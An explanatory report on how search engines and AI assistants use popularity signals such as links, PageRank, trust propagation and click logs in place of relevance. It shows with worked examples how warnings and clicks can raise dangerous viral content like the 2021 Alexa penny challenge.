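# Popularity signals as stand-ins for relevance, and how they carry viral harms into AI answers

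## Popularity, relevance and suitability

In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* and the Washington Examiner. The stunt was a famous challenge, so the answer matched the wording of her request even though it was unsuitable for a child. Any system that picks answers from the web faces this problem because it cannot measure whether a page is a good answer for the person asking. It often has to rely instead on how much attention the page has received, which it can measure.

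A popularity signal measures such attention by counting links from other pages, clicks, votes, visits or people searching for a phrase. A relevance proxy is a popularity signal, or any other measurable quantity, that a system uses in place of relevance. The substitution often works well, but it goes wrong with viral hazards, meaning dangerous or false content that has spread widely because it attracts attention.

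### Four properties of a page

Relevance is how well a page meets the searcher's information need, and being on topic is only part of that. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) lists four other criteria that Xu and Chen identified in people's judgments: novelty, reliability, understandability and scope. People's criteria also change as a search goes on, so a page that helps at the start of a project may be useless a week later.

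Quality depends only on the page itself, including its accuracy, the effort behind it and the trustworthiness of its author. *General Guidelines* (2025), Google's handbook for the human raters who evaluate its search results, separates quality from relevance. Raters must ignore the query when giving a "Page Quality" rating, while a "Needs Met" rating depends on both the query and the result. The handbook also tells raters to disregard traffic statistics when researching a website's reputation, because traffic is not evidence of a good or bad reputation.

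Salience is how prominent something is, whether people praise it, mock it or warn against it. A fire marshal's warning about a stunt adds to the stunt's salience, as does the video that started it, and both raise the count of mentions.

Suitability is whether content is safe and appropriate for the person asking and for how they will use it. Google's handbook covers some of this under quality. Raters must give the lowest rating to a page that encourages unsafe behaviour, and they must judge harm by the likely effect on the most vulnerable viewers, some of whom will not recognise the danger in a stunt video. A page that shows a dangerous activity while discouraging imitation does not normally get that rating. But a page gets one quality rating for everybody, which cannot reflect how suitability changes with the person asking.

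One of the handbook's examples, the query "symptoms of dehydration", compares an article that is on topic but untrustworthy with a page from an authoritative medical site, and only the medical page counts as helpful. Other results for the same query could fall short in different ways. A kidney specialist's review article may be of the highest quality but little use to a parent deciding whether to call a doctor tonight. A video of a marathon runner collapsing may have ten million views and not answer the query. An accurate page on dehydration in adults is relevant to the query as typed, but it is unsuitable if the person is looking after a baby, which the query doesn't reveal, because the signs differ in babies.

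### Why systems use proxies

Relevance starts with a person's need for information. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) describes a model by the researcher Mizzaro in which a person has a real information need, forms a perception of it that may be mistaken, and then puts that perception into a query, which is all the search engine receives.

Researchers ask people whether results are relevant, but these judgments are expensive and inconsistent. *Studies on Relevance, Ranking and Results Display* (2010) points out that judges disagree with one another and that the same judge gives different verdicts at different times. Google's handbook tells raters that people could never rate every page on the open web, so their ratings cannot move a particular page up or down. Google instead uses the ratings to measure how well its search engine works and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results.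 It also has raters compare current results side by side with those from a proposed change. *Credibility in Web Search Engines* (2012) questions whether relevance judgments are enough to test a search engine, given how few studies ask judges about credibility.

Attention, by contrast, can be recorded without asking anyone. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) contrasts explicit feedback, such as buttons for voting a result up or down, with implicit feedback (clicks, time spent on a page, and pages visited after a search). Buttons interrupt people, while clicks require no extra effort and arrive in much larger quantity, though they are noisy and sometimes biased. Links are a similar record, left by people who write web pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which described the link-based method used in Google's search engine, called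 a page's importance "inherently subjective" and proposed measuring "human interest and attention" instead.

Search engines had good reason to use these proxies. By the late 1990s, a search on a broad topic could match many thousands of pages, which Kleinberg (1998) called the Abundance Problem. A sharper test of relevance would not have helped much, because there were more relevant pages than anyone could read. Searchers needed a small set of the most authoritative pages, and links offered a way to find them. A link is a small editorial choice, often made by someone who did not write the linked page, so it is harder to fake than the page's wording. Commercial authors were already changing their wording to rank higher.

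Richardson and Domingos, computer scientists at the University of Washington, wrote that PageRank "greatly improves" the results of web search, while proposing a version that took more account of the query. *How to make the top ten* cites a five-query test by Amento and colleagues in which human assessors approved an average of 60% of the top ten results from link-based ranking. Researchers have also used clicks and page visits to improve the order of top results.

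The main theoretical worry about all such measures is Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. A link is decent evidence of merit while people link to what they admire, but once links bring visitors, people start to buy and trade them. The law applies even when nobody cheats, because a system that searches millions of pages for the highest click counts will also find pages whose clicks have little to do with merit.

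### Open-ended requests

An open-ended request is one that many different answers would satisfy. Google's handbook uses the term "Know Simple" for the opposite kind of query, where most people would agree on the correct answer and it fits in a sentence or two. One of its examples is Barack Obama's height. If a popular page gives the wrong height, a rater can check and find the error. Most queries are not Know Simple, according to the handbook, including searches by people who want ideas or inspiration. "Give me a challenge" is also open-ended, so a rater has no fact to check the answer against.

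Suppose a search engine gives each page the score *s = r + wp*, where *r* is its estimated relevance to the request, *p* is its popularity and *w* is the weight given to popularity. Real systems combine many more signals. For a query about Obama's height, *r* is high for pages that state the figure and low for the rest, so a modest *w* hardly changes the order. For "give me a challenge", thousands of pages have the same *r*, so their order depends entirely on *p*, however small *w* is, and the formula has no term for suitability.

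Such requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted real messages to a GPT-4 chatbot into 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. They included only short, single-turn, non-toxic messages in English and used another model to sort them, so the ratio of roughly three to one may not hold for chatbot use as a whole.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a request can have many valid answers. The request may leave out conditions that matter, as "Recommend me a good book" omits the reader's age, interests and language. Or it may be clear and still allow endless answers, as a request for a proof of a theorem does. Both reasons applied to the child's request for a challenge.

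*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how the omissions affect answers. The researchers start with a complete request and remove technical terms, limits on scope or the user's preferences. They give both versions to an AI research agent, which runs a series of searches before writing an answer, and score both answers against the complete request. The average difference in score measures the effect of the vagueness. In the girl's case, the complete request would have specified something physical, indoors and safe for a ten-year-old.

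Factual questions can have the same defect. The question in the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) does not name the country or the year. A classifier marked between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in four standard test sets as underspecified, and the two models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did significantly worse on them. Requests with a checkable answer are therefore harder to separate from those without one than the Obama example suggests.

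Models tend to choose famous people when a prompt leaves the choice open. Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked models to write about a famous physicist, and the models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Across a range of professions, models produced on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names in ten attempts. They gave more when the researchers asked for alternatives or excluded names already used, so they could produce at least some less obvious answers but did not do so by default.

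Different models also converge on the same answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and the results formed two visible clusters, the larger one describing time as a river. This does not establish that popularity is the cause. The researchers say the causes remain unclear and mention shared data and contamination from machine-written text as possible explanations. Einstein and the river are harmless defaults, but a system with the same tendency, choosing among challenges, would return the best-known one regardless of its safety record.

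### Where popularity enters an assistant

Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Model memory is what it can say from those weights without searching. Popularity can enter at four places, three that shape the weights and one that applies when somebody asks a question.

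Before training a model, developers collect web text with crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page. A page with many incoming links is therefore easier to find. Developers then apply quality filters, which use rules or classifiers to decide which text enters the training set. Some filters use links or votes as a sign that a page is worth keeping.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the collected text. A phrase that occurs ten thousand times has more influence than one that occurs twice. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used the openly available training text of the OLMo models and found that models' judgments of how popular something is matched how often it appeared in that text more closely than they matched its popularity on Wikipedia.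 The effect was strongest in larger models.

Frequency also seems to affect the order in which models produce answers. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026), models asked for candidate answers tended to produce the popular ones earlier, although popularity did not correlate significantly with the answers' plausibility.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) goes further and concludes that every family of models it tested prefers famous wrong answers to obscure right ones. In its harshest multiple-choice test, all three wrong options are more popular than the correct one. The correlation between being right and picking a popular option in that test averaged from −0.76 to −0.95, depending on the family. The test design produces some of that correlation, because every wrong answer, even one guessed at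 random, is more popular than the right one.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on human ratings. Paid workers or ordinary users compare or score its answers, for example with a thumbs-up button, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A rating mostly records whether the rater liked an answer when reading it, before anyone has acted on it.

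In live retrieval, a search system finds pages that match the request while the user waits, and ranks them by score. The assistant's software passes text from the top pages to the model, which bases its answer on that text. This is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. It gives the model current facts and sources it can cite, but any weight the ranking gives to popularity carries over into the answer. A voice assistant may read out only one result, leaving the user no chance to skip a foolish one as they could on a page of ten.

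## Counting links

Links are among the oldest popularity signals in web search. Before the web, scholars already judged journals by how often other journals cited them, and Kleinberg acknowledged drawing on that idea. The simplest version is in-degree, the number of links that point to a page. *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) compares it to majority voting in an election, where each page votes for the pages it links to. The comparison assumes that people link to pages they would recommend, which *Predicting Fame and Fortune* (Upstill, Craswell and Hawking, 2003) calls the link recommendation assumption.

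A plain count treats every link as equal, although a link from a national library probably means more than one from a page somebody made this morning. Sociologists had faced the same problem when ranking people. Boldi and Vigna trace the usual solution to Seeley, who studied which children in a group said they liked which others. Seeley made each child's standing depend on the standing of the children who liked them, and split each child's influence equally among everyone they named.

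### PageRank

Google's founders applied this idea to the web in 1998. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, gave the score of a page *A* as

*PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]*

Here *T₁* to *Tₙ* are the pages that link to *A*, and *C(T)* is the number of links leaving page *T*. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, controls how much of a page's score comes from links. Every page gets the remaining 0.15, even if no page links to it.

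Brin and Page explained the formula with an imaginary "random surfer" who clicks on links without going back. At each page the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is proportional to how often the surfer lands there. A page can therefore score high with many links from ordinary pages or a few from important ones. Their example of an important page was the Yahoo home page, which they thought unlikely to link to anything poor or broken.

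The definition is circular, since each score depends on other scores, but a computer can start with any values and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

Their engine also indexed the words of a link, known as anchor text, under the page the link pointed to, because people often describe a page better than its own text does. A link therefore raises the target page's score and helps that page match searches for the words in the link. A warning such as "never try the penny challenge", with "penny challenge" linked to the stunt's page, has both effects.

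### A four-page web

Suppose the web has four pages about things to do indoors. Page A is a directory that links to the other three. B describes kitchen science experiments, C describes board games, and D describes a dangerous stunt with a wall socket. B, C and D each link back to A, and B also links to C to recommend the board games.

Start every page at 1. The directory receives half of B's score, because B has two links, and all of C's and D's. After one round its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 2.275. The stunt page receives a third of the directory's score, which gives 0.15 + 0.85 × ⅓ = 0.433. Further rounds bring the scores to 1.77 for the directory, 0.93 for the board games and 0.65 each for kitchen science and the stunt. They add up to 4, the number of pages. (Brin and Page wrote that the scores add up to one, which requires dividing each by the number of pages.)

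Now a fire service, a school, a hospital and a newspaper each publish a page warning against the stunt. Each warning's only link goes to the stunt page, D, to show readers the stunt. Nobody links to the warnings yet, so each has the minimum score of 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The stunt page's score rises to 1.58, above the board games page at 1.52. The other scores rise too, because the stunt page passes some of its gain to the directory, which shares it out. Of the original four pages, though, only the stunt page gains a larger share of the surfer's time, rising from 16% to 20%, while the board games page falls from 23% to 19%.

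The formula does not include the reason somebody made a link. A warning counts as much as a recommendation from a page with the same score and the same number of links. A warning from a respected page counts for more than one from an obscure page. If the fire service's page had a score of 2, its single link would pass on 1.7, as much as thirteen of the warnings above.

Other link measures have the same blind spot. Harmonic centrality, which Boldi and Vigna recommend, depends on how few clicks it takes to reach a page from everywhere else:

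*H(x) = sum of 1/dist(y, x) over every other page y*

The distance *dist(y, x)* is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from *y* to *x*, and a page with no route to *x* adds nothing. In the original web, the stunt page scores 2 because it is one click from the directory (1) and two clicks from each of the other pages (½ + ½). The four warnings, each one click away, raise its score to 6. The directory, which is two clicks from each warning, goes from 3 to 5 and loses first place. Common Crawl, whose web archive supplies text for training many language models, uses this measure to help decide what to collect.

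Kleinberg's method gives each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages linking to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. As with PageRank, a computer repeats the calculation until the relative sizes of the scores settle. Hubs help because competitors rarely link to one another. Two car makers, for example, may be connected only through enthusiasts' pages that list both.

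Kleinberg's method runs on pages gathered for a particular query, whereas PageRank gives a page one score for all queries. *Experiments in Social Data Mining* (Amento, Terveen and colleagues, 2003) describes how Kleinberg's method separated the results for "jaguar" into pages about the animal, the car and the football team. In the four-page web, the method treats the warnings as hubs for the stunt, which becomes the top authority by a wide margin.

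The table shows each page's scores before and after the warnings appear. Authority scores are scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Page | In-degree | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: directory | 3 → 3 | 1.77 → 3.24 | 3 → 5 | 1.00 → 0.15 |
| B: kitchen science | 1 → 1 | 0.65 → 1.07 | 2 → 3.33 | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| C: board games | 2 → 2 | 0.93 → 1.52 | 2.5 → 3.83 | 1.00 → 0.39 |
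| D: stunt | 1 → 5 | 0.65 → 1.58 | 2 → 6 | 0.50 → 1.00 |

Boldi and Vigna propose three axioms for a sound measure of importance in a network. One requires this behaviour: a new link must always raise the score of the page it points to. Harmonic centrality was the only measure they examined that satisfied all three. The link axiom makes sense for measuring prominence, since a page that more people link to is more prominent. But if a search engine treats the score as evidence of merit, the link in the fire service's warning will count in the stunt's favour.

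### Link spam and nofollow

The four warnings were honest, but anyone who wants a higher score can create links. Since every page starts with 0.15, a hundred blank pages that each link only to page D would add 12.75 to D's score, many times its previous score. An easier method is to put links on other people's pages. By 2005 blog owners were finding comments such as "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site", left by people hoping to raise their own sites' rankings.

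Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced nofollow, a label that a website can add to the code of a link so that Google gives the link no credit in its rankings. According to the announcement, the label was not a negative vote, so a writer could use it to withhold support from a page but not to vote against it. If all four warning pages had used nofollow, the stunt page would have stayed at 0.65. But the fire service's web editor would have had to know about the label and remember to use it.

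Google (2019) later added two labels, "sponsored" for paid links and "ugc" for links in user-generated content such as comments and forum posts, and kept nofollow for other links that a site does not want to endorse. Together, the three labels are an official list of reasons for linking other than approval. Google also began treating all three as hints, which it may weigh along with other signals. It expected to still leave nofollow links out of ranking in most cases, but it wanted to use the words in them and to study unnatural linking patterns.

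### The DecorMyEyes affair

In November 2010 the New York Times reported on DecorMyEyes, an online shop for designer glasses whose owner, Vitaly Borker, abused customers who complained. Borker told the paper that this was good for business. Search Engine Land's *Google’s “Gold Standard” Search Results Take Big Hit In New York Times* quotes a message from the owner on a complaints site. In it he thanks angry customers for the extra traffic and says, "My goal is NEGATIVE advertisement." Borker had once paid a company to praise the shop online, but found that rudeness worked better and cost nothing.

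The Times reporter, David Segal, said on WNYC Studios' *The Gaming of Google* that Borker believed Google could not distinguish harsh criticism from praise. Segal considered Borker an extreme case, since most of the companies that readers complained about just ignored their customers.

Google replied within days in *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010), which denied that links from complaint sites were behind the shop's ranking and pointed out that many such sites used nofollow. It said some of the shop's most reputable links came from news organisations, including the Times itself and Bloomberg. The Bloomberg article was about a lawsuit against the company behind the shop. Google did not say how much that link had helped.

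Search Engine Land's *No, You Can’t Rank Well Just By Cultivating Terrible Reviews* examined the sources of the shop's more than 14,000 links. Many were on spam sites, and others looked paid for. One was on a New York Times blog about American football and led to the shop's page for a pair of Versace sunglasses. The article credited that link for the shop's high ranking in searches for those sunglasses. Of five complaint sites it checked, three mentioned the shop without linking to it, one used a nofollow link, and one used an ordinary link.

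The first Search Engine Land article left open whether bad reviews helped. Its author, Danny Sullivan, later added that a page on Get Satisfaction, one of the complaint sites, and another on Reseller Ratings did pass credit to the shop. But the shop got these links just by being listed on the sites, so further complaints added nothing. Sullivan also noted that other websites copy reviews and may drop the nofollow label.

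Borker was probably wrong about the cause, though nobody outside Google could see how much weight each link carried. The evidence points mostly to spam, purchased links and incidental press mentions. None of these is a recommendation from a satisfied customer, so the affair is still evidence against treating links as endorsements.

Google considered counting hostile remarks as negative votes but rejected the idea. It would not have worked on the Bloomberg article, which was neutrally worded, and demoting whatever people criticise could make it hard to find information about elected officials or controversial ideas. In 2018 Sullivan, by then at Google, still said of its search algorithm, "It does not recognize sentiment", according to Search Engine Journal.

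Instead, Google wrote an algorithm that detected DecorMyEyes and hundreds of other merchants the company judged to offer an extremely poor experience, and kept its signals secret so that nobody could evade them. Search Engine Land took this to mean that Google had begun using merchant reviews. Google's shopping search had already been showing at least 343 reviews of DecorMyEyes, with an average of three stars out of five. Whatever signals it used, the new algorithm evaluated merchants directly, unlike link counts. CBS News' *Online seller gets 4 years for rape, murder threats* reported that a judge later sentenced Borker, the owner, to four years in prison after hearing from customers he had terrorised.

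### How well links track quality

Link counts contain information about quality. Amento and colleagues asked experts to rate websites and found that measures based on the number of incoming links correlated well with the ratings. So did simple counts of the content on a site. According to *Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings* (2008), an earlier study by Amento's group used pages on five popular topics from Yahoo's directory. People had already checked these pages, since the directory was maintained by hand, and popular topics have plenty of links to count. Results from such pages may not apply to obscure topics or to pages that no editor has seen.

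Upstill and colleagues used a larger sample to study which kinds of companies get high scores. They collected the PageRank of 5,370 company home pages from Google's browser toolbar, which displayed it on a scale from 0 to 10. Companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, scored about one point above the average, as did those on Fortune's list of most admired companies. Companies with the most valuable brands scored about two points above it. Technology companies scored about one point higher, and firms on a list of leading information-technology companies scored two points higher.

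The researchers thought it desirable for a score to detect size, admiration and famous brands, and considered the technology bias undesirable. But revenue and brand value describe a company, and its home page may still be useless to the person searching. Famous brands gained the most, as one would expect from a measure of attention. Oddly, Adobe scored 10 without being in the Fortune 500, while one company on the list scored only 3.

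In this test, PageRank added little to a simple count of incoming links. Its scores had a correlation of 0.767 with the logarithm of that count, and the count predicted the desirable company attributes just as well. Pages with similar counts could still have very different PageRank scores. Akamai, an internet services company, scored 9 with 17,359 incoming links, while a semiconductor company with over 22,000 scored 3. Upstill and colleagues saw no sign that such differences reflected the sites' quality or importance.

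They also tested the claim that PageRank resists spam, using 280 pages linked to a company that sold search engine optimisation (raising websites' rankings). Most of these pages had almost no content and existed to send visitors and PageRank to the company's customers. Among pages with a PageRank score of 6, the spam pages had a median of 44 incoming links, compared with 1,168 for the ordinary companies. Google may already have removed the worst spam from its index, in which case this sample would overstate how well spam usually did, but Google could not have relied on PageRank alone to catch spam pages.

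Researchers disagree about how much PageRank improves search results. Richardson and Domingos thought it improved them greatly, while Boldi and Vigna describe the published evidence on its effectiveness as scarce and mainly negative. Boldi and Vigna also ranked the pages that matched each query in a standard web collection, and found that simple measures based on distance, particularly harmonic centrality, could beat some of the most sophisticated ones. None of these studies tested whether the pages were safe for readers.

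### Starting from trusted pages

Limiting how much any one source can contribute makes link scores harder to manipulate. Amento and colleagues describe a version of Kleinberg's method, by Bharat and Henzinger, in which pages on the same host share a single vote for any document they link to. A spammer therefore gains nothing by adding pages to one site. The four warnings in the worked example would keep their full effect because they come from four separate organisations.

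Brin and Page suggested a more thorough change: giving the starting score to a single page or a chosen group instead of to every page. The random surfer then always returns to one of those pages when bored. They thought this could make it nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately, since a spammer's blank pages would no longer have a score to pass on.

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004, uses this calculation against spam. People inspect a small set of sites and pick the reputable ones as seeds. Trust then flows from the seeds along links, weakening with each step and dividing among the links on each page. Pages close to the seeds score well, however many links they have from elsewhere. Hilltop, a related search engine, ranks pages by links from "expert documents", which are pages that gather links on a particular topic. The current form of PageRank,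 which remains one input to Google's quality score, also involves distance from known good sources.

In the four-page web, the stunt page's score depends heavily on the choice of seeds. If reviewers trust only the kitchen science page, the stunt page receives 11% of the surfer's time, the least of the four original pages. The warnings add nothing, because no path leads to them from the trusted page. Reviewers might just as sensibly choose the fire service instead. Its only link goes to the stunt page, which then receives 23% of the surfer's time, second only to the directory and more than it had under ordinary PageRank. A real fire service page would have many links and pass less trust through each, but some trust would still reach the stunt page.

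TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. This is reasonable for spam, since reputable organisations have little reason to link to a page of fake pharmacy advertisements. But when they warn people about a viral hazard, they do have a reason to link to it, which is to show what to avoid. Seeds chosen for reliability would include many of the organisations most likely to publish such warnings. Unless they leave out the link or mark it nofollow, they pass some of their trust to the page they are warning about.

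## Learning from clicks

Only people who publish web pages can make links, but everyone who uses a search engine leaves a record of clicks. Each click is also tied to a query, so it shows that somebody chose the page after searching for, say, "things to do indoors".

Google's Eric Lehman described the company's dependence on such records in a 2016 presentation to staff. "Beyond some basic stuff, we hardly look at documents," Lehman wrote. "We look at people." Google assumed a page was good if people reacted well to it and probably bad if they reacted badly. Lehman called this account "grossly simplified". The presentation became public as an exhibit in the antitrust case United States v. Google, and Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* quotes it.

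### What a search engine records

Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice prepared for the case list the data Google collects when somebody searches, including the query, clicks and their duration, scrolling, mouse movements over results, the person's location and language, and earlier searches in the same session. Google also records whether and how quickly people return from a page to the results, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

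The simplest way to combine these records is to count how many times people clicked each page for each query. Dividing that count by the number of times the page appeared in the results gives its click-through rate, so 30 clicks from 300 appearances is a rate of 10%. A more complex system uses the records to train a model that predicts clicks from the wording of queries and pages. The model can then score pages for queries nobody has typed before.

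The logs don't directly show whether a result was good. A 2020 Google presentation, also among the exhibits, explains how the company's engineers try to infer this. They start with a small set of results whose quality they already know, compare how people behaved towards the good and bad ones, and look for the same patterns in the rest of the logs. The presentation warns that people are erratic and that this method produces only statistical correlations. For example, someone who clicks three results has probably found three bad ones, because a good first result would have ended the search.

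Search engines usually treat a long visit as a sign that a page was useful and a quick return to the results as a sign that it wasn't. But someone who wants a phone number may leave satisfied after five seconds, and someone who stays for ten minutes may be struggling to find anything on a badly organised page.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) reported in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* that early research on visit length had mixed results. Two studies found that reading time reflected people's interest in news stories, and another found that it helped predict relevance in general browsing. But Kelly and Belkin found that it did not indicate relevance when people were searching for information, because it varied too much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues had more success when they combined reading time with other behaviour,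 such as how people left the results page.

### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to click a result because it is placed high, regardless of its merit. Joachims, Granka and their colleagues measured it by tracking the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They got usable eye recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second.

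In the first phase, students looked at the top two listings (the title, address and short extract shown for each result) about equally often but clicked the first far more. They often clicked the first without comparing the two. Before clicking it, they had looked at the second listing only 57% of the time and the sixth only 4%.

The top result might have drawn the most clicks because Google had put the better page first. To test this, the researchers secretly changed the order of results in the second phase. Some students saw Google's normal ranking, some saw it with the top two results swapped, and others saw all ten in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the listings by how promising they looked for answering the question.

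The table counts the cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one listing to the other.

| Order of results | Listing the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Position affected which listing students clicked. The better listing received 34 of 36 clicks when it came first and 9 of 24 when it came second. The numbers are small and the participants were all undergraduates at one university, but the effect was statistically significant in both the normal and the swapped conditions. The researchers called it trust bias because they suspected that students trusted Google to put the best result at the top.

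Students did respond to quality. When the researchers reversed the results, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, as students went further down the page to find something better. They also clicked on worse results. Judges had ranked the listings on each page, with 1 as the best, and the average rank of the ones students clicked worsened from 2.10 to 2.45. A mediocre page can therefore collect more clicks when the pages around it are poor.

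One way to reduce these biases is to treat a click as a comparison. If somebody skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably preferred it to the two above. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between the judges themselves. But every such preference favours a lower result over a higher one, so a system that learns only from these preferences tends to reverse the existing order, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) pointed out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*.

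### Correcting for position

The 2016 paper starts from what researchers call the examination model. For somebody to click a result, they must both see it and find it attractive enough to click:

*P(click) = P(seen) × P(click if seen)*

The first probability depends only on the result's position, while the second depends on the result itself and the person looking at it. To estimate the second probability from recorded clicks, a search engine has to remove the effect of the first.

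Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by its propensity, the probability that people saw the result at that position. A click on a result that few people see therefore counts more than a click on one that nearly everyone sees.

Suppose 200 people search for "things to do indoors". The kitchen science page appears near the top, where 80% of people see it, and gets 40 clicks. The stunt page appears lower down, where 20% see it, and gets 20 clicks. The corrected figures are

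*kitchen science: 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50*

*stunt: 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100*

Of the 160 people who saw the kitchen science page, a quarter (40) clicked it. Of the 40 who saw the stunt, half (20) did, so kitchen science got twice as many clicks. If all 200 people had seen both pages, the expected numbers of clicks would have been 50 for kitchen science and 100 for the stunt. Correcting for how many people saw each page therefore reverses their order.

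The arithmetic is right, and the stunt was more attractive to the people who saw it. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) describes the method as estimating whether a person would click a document if they examined it. The calculation leaves out what happens after the click. If five of the 20 people who clicked the stunt burned their hands, its corrected figure would still be 100. The correction can raise a good page that was ranked too low, but it can also raise a viral hazard whose low position had been limiting its clicks.

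To use the method, a search engine needs to know how often people see each position. The 2016 paper estimates this by swapping the top result with a lower one in some searches, chosen at random. The result itself stays the same, so any change in its click-through rate comes from the move. If people click it 30% of the time at the top and 6% of the time in fifth place, they are a fifth as likely to see fifth place as the top. The search engine needs only these ratios, because multiplying every corrected figure by the same number doesn't change their order.

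Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for a week and used 21 days of clicks to train two rankers, one with the correction and one without. They then mixed the two rankers' results into a single list and recorded whose results people clicked more. The corrected ranker won 95 queries and lost 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the site's hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties. Because clicks decided the winner, the test showed that people found the corrected results more attractive, but it didn't show that the articles were better.

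In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected ranker hardly improved with more clicks. More data reduces random error but not position bias, which skews clicks in the same direction every time. The corrected ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained directly on human judgments.

The correction becomes unstable when a position is rarely seen. If 1% of people see a result, one accidental click counts as 100. Joachims and colleagues therefore tested a minimum value for the propensity (the chance that a result is seen), which makes the correction less exact but stops a few clicks from dominating. With a minimum of 10%, the accidental click would count as 10. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), which worked with data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, used much smaller weights, rising from 1 for the top result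 to 2.51 for the tenth. Its researchers suspected that invalid clicks and deliberate attacks in the logs had interfered with a method that learned the weights automatically.

A result that nobody sees is a harder problem, because the calculation would divide by zero. For example, a voice assistant that reads out only its top result gets no reactions to the second or third, so no weighting of its records can show whether people would have preferred them. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* points out that existing methods also assume an average user, although people differ in how far down the page they look.

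### Clickbait and satisfaction

People decide whether to click before they see the page. Clickbait exploits this with a title or picture that promises more than the page delivers. In the examination model, a misleading title raises the probability of a click once somebody has seen the result, just as a useful page would, so correcting for position does not remove clickbait's advantage.

The model allows for mistaken clicks. In one simulation by Joachims and colleagues, people clicked every relevant result they saw and 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of all clicks went to irrelevant results. With enough data, the method could still learn the right order. Even when nearly 60% of clicks went to irrelevant results, the corrected ranker beat the uncorrected one.

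The proof that mistaken clicks do no lasting harm assumes that every irrelevant result is equally likely to attract them. Clickbait violates this assumption. If a quarter of the people who see a plain but useful page click it, and half of those who see a misleading one do, more data will only reinforce the ranking of the misleading page above the useful one. Yue, Patel and Roehrig studied the attractiveness of results as a separate source of bias in clicks, and Joachims and colleagues suggested extending their own model to include it. That would require measuring how much of a page's appeal comes from its presentation and how much from its usefulness.

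The largest public test of clicks against expert judgment used click records from Baidu. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained a range of models on millions of searches and tested them on about 7,000 queries for which experts had rated the results. They found strong position bias in the records. Correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently improve the rankings, as measured by the expert ratings, and sometimes made them worse.

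The models also ranked pages worse than BM25, a much older formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 scored 9.54 on a measure that rewards putting relevant pages near the top, compared with 8.48 for the best model trained on clicks and 6.69 for a random order. When the researchers gave some models the BM25 scores as an input and trained them on clicks, those models still ranked pages worse than BM25 alone.

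Clicks may still contain information about relevance. The models learned from the top ten results that Baidu displayed, whereas the experts also rated pages from much further down the top thousand candidates. A model that has seen few bad pages may not learn to recognise them. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) also describes click data as incomplete, with few truly irrelevant examples.

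Alternatively, the experts and the searchers may have wanted different things. An expert sees a query without knowing why somebody typed it, while the searcher may have a particular need that an unusual page meets. Hager and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right, and they limited their conclusions to the Baidu data. But they showed that a system can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at finding what experts consider relevant.

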